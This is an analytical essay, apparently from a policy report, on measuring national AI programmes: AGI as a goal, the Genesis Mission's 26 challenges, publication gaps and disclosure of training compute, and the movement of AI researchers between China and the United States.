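The relation between resources and results is somewhat clearer than it was for Strategic Computing. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11%. This relationship is useful for planning, but it only describes how well a model predicts text. Nobody knows what level of error would amount to AGI, or whether any would.

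### Is AGI an end state?

A government can easily write AGI down as a goal, as the US-China Commission did, but definitions of the term differ. Levin and Maas use it for systems that are at least at human level in every cognitive domain. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A model might meet OpenAI's definition and still be very bad at something a child can do, so two programmes could both aim at AGI but be trying to build different systems.

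In *A Manhattan Project for AI?* (2024), the columnist Satyen Bordoloi contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb project, which had measurable milestones and a device that would either work or not. He argues that the goal of AGI keeps shifting because people disagree on whether human-level intelligence means passing tests, making art, solving hard problems or understanding emotions.

A sponsor doesn't need everyone to agree on what intelligence is, however. It could choose a demanding set of tasks, fix the pass mark and appoint outside judges. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Such a panel can settle a contractual question even if the definition of intelligence remains disputed. But a test of this kind could be gamed in a way that an atomic explosion could not. If developers train towards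 the test, a system could pass without having the general ability the test was meant to detect.

Like CNAS, Bordoloi thinks AI lacks an end point, but he contrasts it too sharply with the bomb. When the Manhattan Project reached its goal in 1945, only one stage of nuclear weapons development ended. Weapons production went on, and theorists returned to the hydrogen bomb almost at once. AGI would be an even less natural stopping place, since many people expect a human-level system to help build better ones, and an official who stopped there would give up the gains just as they were becoming largest.

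It would also be hard to keep an AGI programme from serving other goals. The computers that train a frontier model can also run models for customers, whose payments help a private laboratory fund its next model. A government could order a programme to stop serving customers, but it would then have to replace the revenue. A state could still organise a programme around AGI, but it would have to set its own test for success and its own stopping rule, and defend both against people with good reasons to change them.

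Progress towards narrower targets is somewhat easier to check. In October 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an AI system able to work as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Because research is a recognisable job, outsiders could give the system an unpublished question, let it work for a month and ask specialists who are not told who wrote the result to judge it. Sebastien Laye's target of ten years of AI progress in one would be harder to check, since nobody can know what the ten years would otherwise have brought.

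So far OpenAI has mostly judged its own progress, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it announced that it had reached the intern stage by its own measurements. An automated researcher is also an odd end point, because its purpose is to make further progress. OpenAI sells products to a great many people as well, so the target guides only part of the company. The target is a written end state, and there could be an agreed way to measure it if outsiders did the measuring, but it does not exclude other goals. A physical target can be easier to check, such as the reported Chinese aim of making working chips on a domestically built machine by 2028.

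### Twenty-six challenges

The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity by a set date, but there is no agreed way to measure it. IFP objects to the 26 challenges the Energy Department has set under that aim, and points out that the Manhattan Project, the mission's declared model of urgency, "had one goal, not 26". The challenges include unifying particle physics and cosmology, designing buildings, speeding up fusion, predicting water supplies and digitising old nuclear records. Most grew out of existing projects at the department's 17 national laboratories. A recent call for applications listed 21 priority areas that only partly overlap with the challenges.

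The 26 Genesis challenges are mostly separate goals that share some tools. A better forecast of water supplies, for example, is worth having whether or not fusion arrives any sooner. The Manhattan Project also had dozens of tasks, but they depended on one another. Kistiakowsky's explosives would have been useless without uranium-235 or plutonium, and the metal would have been useless without a way to assemble it.

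Several of the department's 26 challenges would work well as single goals. The nuclear energy challenge aims to at least halve the time needed to deploy reactors and to cut their operating costs by more than 50%. The electricity grid challenge seeks decisions 20 to 100 times faster. IFP wants the department to choose a handful of challenges with measurable outcomes like these. It also wants officials to decide whether their priority is the challenges or the shared platform of data, models and computers, because the best programme for one may not suit the other. The department had invited applications for $294 million of work on the challenges, or about $11 million each if it funded all 26 equally.

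Choosing would be politically difficult. The laboratories work on different parts of the department's mission, and IFP expects members of Congress to resist a programme that does nothing for their state or district. Groves faced much less resistance of this kind because few members knew what they were funding.

IFP does not want Genesis to become a Manhattan Project either. It warns the department against committing all its resources to the mission, and says that advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, grew partly from small early investments. A research agency has good reasons to fund work that has no known use yet, and those reasons count against organising the whole agency around one goal or describing it as if it were organised that way.

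## Measuring publication and disclosure

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist and Red Army lieutenant, searched foreign physics journals for papers on fission. According to Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that the Germans and the Western Allies must all be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The Nuclear Museum records a letter to Igor Kurchatov that year.

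Flerov had a good idea of what should have been in the journals, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, without a neutron hitting them. American physicists would normally have tested or disputed such a finding, but none responded. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov, considered this complete lack of response one of the things that convinced the Soviets that a bomb was under way, according to the physicist Herbert York, whom JF Ptak Science Books quotes.

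Flerov was right about the Americans, but Moscow already had better evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* dates the first intelligence reports on the British and American work to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. Fission papers were missing partly because American editors had been sending them for review since 1940, and partly because war work left physicists little time to write them. No one could tell from the missing papers how far each country had got.

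Anyone can repeat Flerov's inference more carefully, in four steps:

1. Choose a group of researchers before looking at its recent output. Otherwise it is tempting to pick a group because it has gone quiet.
2. Estimate how many papers the group would have published if nothing had changed, using its past output and allowing for changes in its size.
3. Count the papers that appear, and wait long enough for late ones.
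4. List the possible explanations for any shortfall and ask what else each of them predicts.

The publication gap is the expected number of papers minus the number that appear.

### A drop from 40 papers to 25

Suppose a laboratory has averaged 40 papers a year and this year publishes 25, which is 15 papers, or 37.5%, below its average. Some of that gap could be bad luck, such as slow referees or a project that overran. If papers appear independently at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k papers is e^(−40) × 40^k / k!. Summing this for k from 0 to 25 gives the probability of 25 or fewer papers, about 0.0076, so chance alone would produce a count this low roughly once in 130 years.

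That probability is too low for most laboratories. Papers come in clusters, because teams share data and write for the same deadlines. If the variance of the yearly count is three times what the Poisson distribution assumes, the probability of 25 papers or fewer rises to about 8% (using a negative binomial distribution). The baseline matters just as much. If a quarter of the researchers left last year, the laboratory should expect 30 papers rather than 40, and the Poisson probability of 25 or fewer is about 21%. An analyst who watches many laboratories will also see false alarms. With 100 independent laboratories that each average 40 papers, there is a 53% chance that at least one will publish 25 or fewer in a given year by luck.

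If the analyst has ruled out luck and departures, they can use Bayes' rule to compare the remaining explanations. They multiply the prior probability of each explanation by the chance that it would produce the observed drop, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The priors and chances below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Probability before the count | Chance of such a drop if true | Probability after the count |
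|---|---|---|---|
| State secrecy | 5% | 80% | 7.7% |
| Commercial secrecy | 50% | 60% | 57.7% |
| Change of topic | 45% | 40% | 34.6% |

The drop in publication is real, and state secrecy predicts it best, but the probability of state secrecy has barely changed. Companies guarding a product also stop publishing, as do teams that have moved to a field where results take longer. The probability of such a drop is 80% under state secrecy and 60% under commercial secrecy, so the drop multiplies the odds of state secrecy relative to commercial secrecy by only 1.33. Different starting odds would give different final odds, but the multiplier would stay the same.

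The analyst needs evidence that is more likely under some explanations than others. Suppose university groups in the same field, with nothing to sell, stop publishing in the same months. If the chance of this is 50% under state secrecy, 2% under commercial secrecy and 5% after a change of topic, the probability of state secrecy rises from 7.7% to about 57%. Flerov's evidence was closer to this, because researchers in several countries had stopped publishing at the same time and hardly anyone had a fission product to sell.

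### What the records miss

Databases such as Scopus and OpenAlex link papers to authors and institutions, and mistakes in these links can create false gaps in publication records. Software may merge two researchers named Wei Zhang into one, or split one researcher into two. A professor who also works for a company may list only the university on a paper. The databases cover Chinese-language journals less completely than English-language ones, which makes it harder to compare China with English-speaking countries.

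Machine-learning researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings and often post a preprint months earlier. A count that includes both may include the same paper twice, while a count of proceedings alone will leave out rejected papers, which make up most submissions to the largest AI conferences. A laboratory that misses one deadline can appear to have published nothing for half a year.

Patent applications become public even later, because the US patent office normally publishes them 18 months after the first filing. Most applications from autumn 2026 will therefore not appear until spring 2028. An applicant who gives up foreign patents can ask the office not to publish the application unless it grants the patent. Many AI developers also keep training methods as trade secrets and never apply to patent them.

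The patent system offers one direct count of state secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret and can withhold the patent if a government agency decides that disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. The totals do not show which subjects the orders cover, so a rise could come from AI, radar or another field. Inventors in classified programmes may also never apply for a patent.

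Developers often publish a report with a new model, but they choose what goes into it. Released weights are harder to embellish because anyone who downloads them can count the parameters (the individual weights) and test what the model can do. However, the file does not record how much computation or what text the developer used in training. A model that its developer keeps private may not appear in any of these records.

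### Embargoes and reassignments at DeepMind

Insiders at Google DeepMind have described why some papers go unpublished. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that certain papers had to wait six months and that researchers needed several approvals. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind reportedly held back results that made Google's own models look weak and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

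All of this comes from one newspaper investigation, so it is a single piece of evidence however many outlets repeat it. The scientists described rules and motives but gave no count of missing papers. Their testimony is still evidence of commercial secrecy specifically, which a count could not provide.

An embargo should also affect publication counts differently from permanent suppression. Suppose a laboratory finishes 40 papers a year at a steady rate and begins to hold half of them for six months. In the first year, 10 papers are delayed into the next, so outsiders count 30. In the second year, those 10 appear and another 10 are delayed, so the count returns to 40. If the laboratory never released the held papers, the count would stay at 20. A few years of data could therefore distinguish delay from suppression, but would not show who ordered either.

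In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors at DeepMind had been reassigned during the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. If those researchers now publish fewer papers on proteins, the simplest explanation is that they have changed topic.

### The transparency index and its missing compute figures

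A company can publish many papers and still disclose little about its products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to score developers on what they reveal about their flagship models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. This was apparently still the latest edition in mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported the fall and warned that the criteria had changed.

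The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote many indicators for 2025 and scored a different mix of companies. They also had to gather information on six companies that did not supply it, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of the decline is still real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6.00 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but in 2025 it gave no such figure.

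The spread of the scores is better evidence about state secrecy than their average. Two American companies, IBM and xAI, scored 95 and 14. A general government order to hide such information should have lowered both scores. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. They suggest that the biggest American developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

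Only a few indicators would help someone looking for a hidden national programme. They include the company's organisation chart, its division of computing power between teams, and its largest government contracts. A company could stop disclosing all of these and still raise its total score by publishing more about its terms of use. The score covers the flagship model and leaves out anything the company has not released.

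Companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's AI Index, reports that developers most often released notable models in 2025 through an API, which lets people use a model while it stays on the developer's computers. Most developers did not publish their training code.

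Outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute, C, with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Developers of closed frontier models usually publish neither number, and they appear to have published no training-compute figures for their 2026 models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission, but not the public, when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company used most of its chips on the model it sells or on one that only its staff, or a government, can use.

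### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that report solutions to, or progress on, hundreds of open problems. It also published some of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing use, and the number of problems attempted, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it had not disclosed the model's name. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had set up had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing used.

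OpenAI also disclosed little of the model's reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI gave abridged summaries of the reasoning for 10 of them. OpenAI did disclose that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, an improvement on its practice earlier in the year. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) pointed out that readers did not know how many attempts had failed. The October figures still do not give a reliable success rate, because OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish.

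Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, and they quickly spotted problems in the AI-generated proofs that OpenAI released. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after someone identified a sign error, and revised fourteen more. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But a correct proof does not show whether claims about the model are true. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until they could use the model and repeat the results.

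The release would also make a simple count of papers unreliable. Suppose a laboratory that normally publishes 40 papers a year publishes 25 of its own this year and 722 by a model. Its total has risen, but it may have stopped publishing anything about how it trains models. Analysts therefore need separate baselines for separate subjects, and they can no longer assume that a laboratory's output depends mainly on how many researchers it employs.

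OpenAI announced a later result 47 days after its model wrote the proof. The result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the model's written proof that the theory exists mathematically to 9 September 2026. The company waited for a Lean version of the proof, which it finished on 16 October, and announced the result ten days later.

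Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that OpenAI left the decision on releasing the 1,147-page proof to five physicists. On 10 November they said they were satisfied with the result. They had published about a million lines of Lean code but not the readable proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They released everything they had on 25 November, 77 days after the model wrote the proof.

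In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defend withholding the proof during review. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish what the company had announced, so they had to devise stronger tests, which the work passed. They also found that the work gave too little credit to earlier research. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile blog post, objects that OpenAI had already publicised its claim, so withholding the proof only stopped experts from challenging it. This objection is strong, because a check before release protects readers from a bad claim only if the claim is withheld too. For anyone measuring a gap, the episode also adds a cause to the fourth step, since outside reviewers kept the proof from the public for the last month.

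### What Chinese model reports disclose

Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their leading models, often with a detailed technical report. The 2024 and 2025 reports on DeepSeek's V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 give enough information to apply the 6ND rule. All three models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimates below count only these active parameters.

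| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Computing time disclosed | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 2.788 million chip-hours | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3, largest version | 235 billion (22 billion) | 36 trillion | None | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | None | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

Dividing the estimated operations by DeepSeek's chip-hours provides a rough check. The result is about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is plausible for the Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek says it used. The figures are therefore consistent, although a company could invent consistent figures to mislead.

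DeepSeek priced the GPU hours used for training at $2 each, which produced the widely quoted training cost of about $5.6 million. The company disclosed in its report that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes chip purchases and staff salaries, so it is far below the cost of DeepSeek's whole programme.

The reports give much less detail about data. They describe broad types of training text and some of the processing, but do not list the sources fully enough for anyone to rebuild the collection. Readers also would not expect technical documents to cover state funding, government customers or models that the company has withheld. Publishing a model's weights therefore reveals very little about the company beyond that one product.

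These omissions also occur outside China. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and the American company Meta an average of 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A private company can release its weights while withholding most of what a rival would need to repeat the work. The publication also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, so state involvement evidently does not require secrecy.

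DeepSeek's V3 report names its contributors and marks those who have left the company, so outsiders can try to track their careers even where the report omits technical details.

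## Measuring the movement of researchers

A researcher can move to another country, to another company in the same country, or from a company into government. When an engineer in Hangzhou leaves Alibaba for DeepSeek, Alibaba might lose out, but China does not. A government secretly building its own AI project would have to recruit from companies and universities, as the Manhattan Project recruited physicists. Moves into government would therefore reveal the most about a national programme, but they are also the hardest to observe.

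The same measures work for all these movements. The retention rate is the share of a defined group still in the same place after a set time. Net flow is the number of people who arrive minus the number who leave. The yearly exit rate is the share of those present at the start of a year who leave during it. If this rate is constant and R is the retention rate after t years, the yearly exit rate is 1 − R^(1/t).

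A hypothetical company has 200 researchers. Four years later, 120 still work there, 50 have joined other companies in the same country, 20 have joined companies abroad and 10 have gone into government. Meanwhile, the company has hired 100 new researchers: 70 from other companies in the country, 25 from companies abroad and 5 from government.

| Place | Still there, of 200 | Retention rate | Net flow | Yearly exit rate |
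|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 120 | 60% | 100 − 80 = +20 | 12.0% |
| The country | 180 | 90% | 25 − 20 = +5 | 2.6% |
| The private sector | 190 | 95% | 5 − 10 = −5 | 1.3% |

The company grew even though 40% of its researchers left over four years. Only a tenth of them left the country, which had a slight net gain in researchers. Dividing 40% by four gives 10% a year, which understates the exit rate because the original group shrinks each year.

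### Finding people in public records

Analysts usually start with papers, because authors state where they work and a series of papers gives a rough career history. They then fill the gaps from CVs, personal websites and professional profiles. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes this approach and records both the country where a person works and the country where the employer has its headquarters. Someone at Tencent's American office therefore counts as working in the United States for a Chinese company. Without both entries, an analyst could mistake a change of employer for a change of country.

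Visa records are of limited use to outsiders because governments publish totals by nationality or employer but rarely publish names. A visa also doesn't show whether the holder came or later left. Staff profiles are voluntary, and LinkedIn, the largest source of them, closed its last service for mainland China in 2023.

Researchers' origins are difficult to establish because papers do not give nationality. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports a study in which the number of scientists returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The researchers defined a returnee as an "ethnically Chinese" scientist whose affiliation shifts from overseas to China. An analyst who guesses ethnicity from names will count a Californian named Chen who takes a job in Shanghai as a returnee. Most AI studies instead use the country of the first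 degree, which avoids guessing from names but counts a Chinese citizen who was an undergraduate at Berkeley as American.

Author lists are also an unreliable measure of staffing. DeepSeek's first paper listed 86 authors and separately named 53 people in business, compliance, design and data annotation. Forty of those 53 were listed as authors on later papers, so counting authors would show a burst of hiring that may never have happened. Nine names appear in only one of the two published versions of the author list for DeepSeek's R1 model.

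Some researchers deliberately disappear when they join a secret programme. Wang Ganchang, a Chinese physicist whose group had discovered a new particle at a laboratory near Moscow, joined China's bomb programme in 1961, took the name Wang Jing and stayed out of public view for 17 years. But a search for missing Chinese physicists in the 1960s would also have found people who had retired or fallen from political favour. Researchers can change work without changing employer, too. On paper, the civilian scientists at Los Alamos worked for the University of California.

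Missing people distort some measures far more than others. Suppose the analyst studying the invented company cannot find 12 of the 180 people counted as still in the country. The country's retention rate could then be anywhere from 84% to 90%, which is a tolerable range. But if all 12 had joined a secret programme, the number who went into government would be 22 instead of 10.

### What the talent counts found

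MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago, produced an influential early count. It randomly sampled 186 papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a selective machine-learning conference, and looked up all 867 authors. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that researchers with first degrees from China made up 47% of the sample, up from 29% in 2019. Over the same three years, the share of authors working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, and the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%.

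The margin of error was 7 percentage points, about twice what it would be for 867 authors chosen separately. It is larger because co-authors often work in the same place.

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published a much larger count in September 2026. It covered NeurIPS 2025, which had 25,677 authors, and used the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the conference's submission site. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that 41% of the researchers they traced worked in China and 34% in the United States. Their figures for 2022 were 27% and 46%.

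InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that 10,280 authors were traced, about 40% of the total. China's seven-point lead amounts to about 720 people in that sample, which leaves out roughly 15,400 authors. If the United States leads by five points or more among the missing authors, it is still ahead overall. The missing authors are a more serious worry than ordinary sampling error because Chinese and American researchers may well differ in how fully they complete their online profiles.

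The comparison with 2022 also depends on the baseline. The American share fell by 8 points from MacroPolo's figure and by 12 from Ma and Yang's. Both 2022 figures are within MacroPolo's margin of error, and China's share rose by 13 or 14 points on either baseline, so there is little doubt about the direction of change. The size of China's share is less certain. Ma and Yang found that 57% of the researchers they traced had taken their first degree in China, while City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from The Economist showing that half of the presenters at the same conference had begun their careers there.

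China's share can rise without any researchers moving. NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so many of the authors in the latest count were probably students or schoolchildren at the time of the first. InfoCom reports that 69% of the researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. These percentages describe two different groups of people, so the increase doesn't establish that retention rose. The percentage would also rise if new graduates stayed in China and every Chinese researcher already in California remained there.

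Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, returned to the Paulson Institute's 2019 sample of 675 authors, 100 of whom had taken their first degree in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 worked for Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere, an exit rate of about 2.3% a year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in data through 2018 that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed American AI doctorates stayed at least five years, which works out at an exit rate of 2.1% a year. The groups differ and 100 people is a small sample (the true retention rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%), but these data show no sign of a mass departure during years of worsening US-China relations.

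Ma and Yang's study also produced a ratio that the press has reported in two ways. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one in China had "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* describes that one as a researcher who moved from the United States to China, which could include a Chinese graduate going home. The Straits Times' wording probably excludes such graduates. In both versions, the 30 had built up over many years, so the ratio does not mean that 30 people left China in 2025 for each one who arrived. IANS adds that recent American visa limits and funding cuts may not yet show in the data, since many of these researchers decided where to live before the changes.

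Movement between employers is less well measured. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used data on 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift of AI talent to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Studies that rely on papers can miss researchers who make this move. Google ranked first among workplaces in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua University had overtaken it by the time of Ma and Yang's count. Google may have lost researchers, or stricter vetting at DeepMind may have kept their papers out of the conference.

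### The careers behind DeepSeek's papers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) of the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, used the publication database OpenAlex to trace the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point had an American affiliation, most of them for a single year.

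The Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors in June 2026. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, down slightly from 55.2% a year earlier. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China.

Zegart and Johnston take these figures as evidence that China can train frontier researchers at home and that the United States trains people it then fails to keep. The first conclusion is sound, but the second does not follow. The sample includes only DeepSeek's authors, so a Chinese student who trained at Stanford and stayed at Google could not have been in it, and it cannot show how often people return to China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in the United States, which is the right group for the question, and found that most had stayed.

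The database also seems to have merged people who share a name. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current affiliations of DeepSeek's authors, though both are unlikely employers for people training language models. It shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but in the usual accounts of his life he studied at Zhejiang University and started an investment fund in China. One of the longest American careers in the study is that of a Minghua Zhang at Stony Brook University, where a well-known climate scientist has the same name.

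Such mistakes mostly add foreign affiliations to people who never left. The true share of DeepSeek authors with entirely Chinese careers may be higher than the study reports, which would strengthen its case about Chinese training. The figures on who went to America and came back are less reliable, especially for the nine authors who spent five or more years there, because a few merged records could change them substantially.

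The same lists show that authorship is a poor measure of retention within a company. DeepSeek credits former staff, so a count of names alone misses departures. In 2025, 31 people had written all five papers, and in 2026, 31 people had written all seven. Anyone who wrote all seven also wrote the first five, so these are the same 31 people if the researchers counted in the same way both times. The counts would then suggest that DeepSeek had kept all of them, but one, Luo Fuli, announced in November 2025 that she was working for Xiaomi.

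### Qian Xuesen

A retention rate counts everyone equally, but the effect of a 2.3% annual exit rate depends on who leaves. Ten of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied left for China. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest open-weight models. Two others took leading roles at large Chinese technology companies.

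The most damaging departure of a researcher on record is probably that of Qian Xuesen, an aerodynamics expert who came to the United States from China in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War, and applied for American citizenship in 1949. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance, alleging that he had been a Communist, which he denied. Qian decided to return to China. Officials seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and then confined him to the Los Angeles area, partly so that his knowledge would be out of date before he left.

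In 1955, after barring Qian Xuesen from leaving for five years, the United States let him go to China while it was negotiating over Americans held there. The following year he became the first director of China's missile research academy. China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had opposed letting Qian leave, later called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

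The Soviet Union supplied China with rockets and engineers until 1960, and China would probably have had missiles eventually without Qian. Holding him in America for five years still failed to achieve its purpose. His technical knowledge became dated, but he could still train engineers and organise a research programme, and he had apparently intended to stay in America until the government treated him as a spy.

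Milder pressure can also drive researchers away. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of American university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. They also describe a series of indictments, many of which collapsed. Most of the researchers they studied stayed anyway, so one famous case is a poor guide to how often restrictions backfire.

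### A test of China's travel approvals

China now reportedly requires some of its AI researchers to get official approval before travelling abroad. The aim is to keep knowledge in the country, and a Qian-like effect would appear as young researchers leaving before the rules apply to them. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose earlier in their careers whether to stay or leave.

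An analyst could test this by comparing people whom the rules probably affect with similar people whom they probably do not. Nobody outside the government has the list of affected people. Information Age reports that authorities choose people by the importance of their work and not by seniority alone, so a list of senior executives would be a poor substitute. It would be better to use everyone named in a research role in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's model reports before 2026. DeepSeek's V3 report, for example, lists 148 people in research and engineering separately from those who annotated data or handled compliance.

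The comparison group could be published researchers at Chinese companies that work on less sensitive uses of AI, such as games or online shopping. They face the same air fares and foreign visa rules. University professors would be less suitable because the Chinese government has restricted travel by prominent ones for years.

If A is the share of the affected group that attends a foreign conference and C is the same share for the comparison group, the estimated effect is

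(A after − A before) − (C after − C before).

Comparing the two groups works only if they were following similar trends before the policy. The analyst should therefore plot both for several earlier years, but China's pandemic border controls lasted until January 2023, so the only recent years without them are 2023 to 2025. Even at the end of 2025, flights between China and the United States were below 30% of their pre-pandemic level.

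The NeurIPS workshops of December 2026 suit the test unusually well because they are split among three cities, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). Difficulties with American visas should reduce Chinese attendance only in Atlanta, while refusals by Beijing could reduce it in all three. The analyst would have to count speakers and presenters who appeared, because a researcher can have a paper accepted without attending.

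Co-authorship with foreigners should change more slowly, because many papers that appear in late 2026 come from collaborations that began before the restrictions, and people can write together without meeting. To measure early-career departures, the analyst would take researchers within three years of their first paper from a Chinese institution and record what share next work abroad. Language-model researchers could be the affected group, and researchers in a neighbouring field such as statistics could be the comparison group.

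| Result, relative to the comparison group | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Attendance falls in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta | Strong evidence that the approvals keep people at home |
| Attendance falls only in Atlanta | Ambiguous: American visa rules, or a Chinese policy of refusing trips to the United States |
| Co-authorship falls but attendance does not | Probably company secrecy or cautious foreign partners |
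| Early-career departures rise in language-model research only | Fits the prediction that people leave early, but higher foreign pay could also cause it |
| Nothing changes | Ambiguous: easy approvals, few people on the list, or too small a sample |

The last result is quite likely even if the policy is severe. Suppose each group has 200 people, and 40% of each attended a foreign conference in 2025. If the government has listed a quarter of the affected group and refuses all their trips, the group's attendance falls only from 40% to 30%. In groups this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about 14 points in either direction, so the analyst could easily miss a total ban on 50 people. Following the same individuals from year to year or adding more companies would narrow that margin.

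Adding companies creates another problem. Because many restrictions are unpublished, the comparison group may include people who are also on the list. Their attendance would fall too, which would shrink the estimated effect towards zero. Business Standard reports that Beijing plans to add names over time, so a comparison group with no listed people in May might include some by December. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes separate exit-ban rules that took effect in mid-September, so a fall in December attendance could come from either policy. Attendance at conferences in the summer of 2026, after the first reports of approvals but before the exit-ban rules, would help separate their effects.

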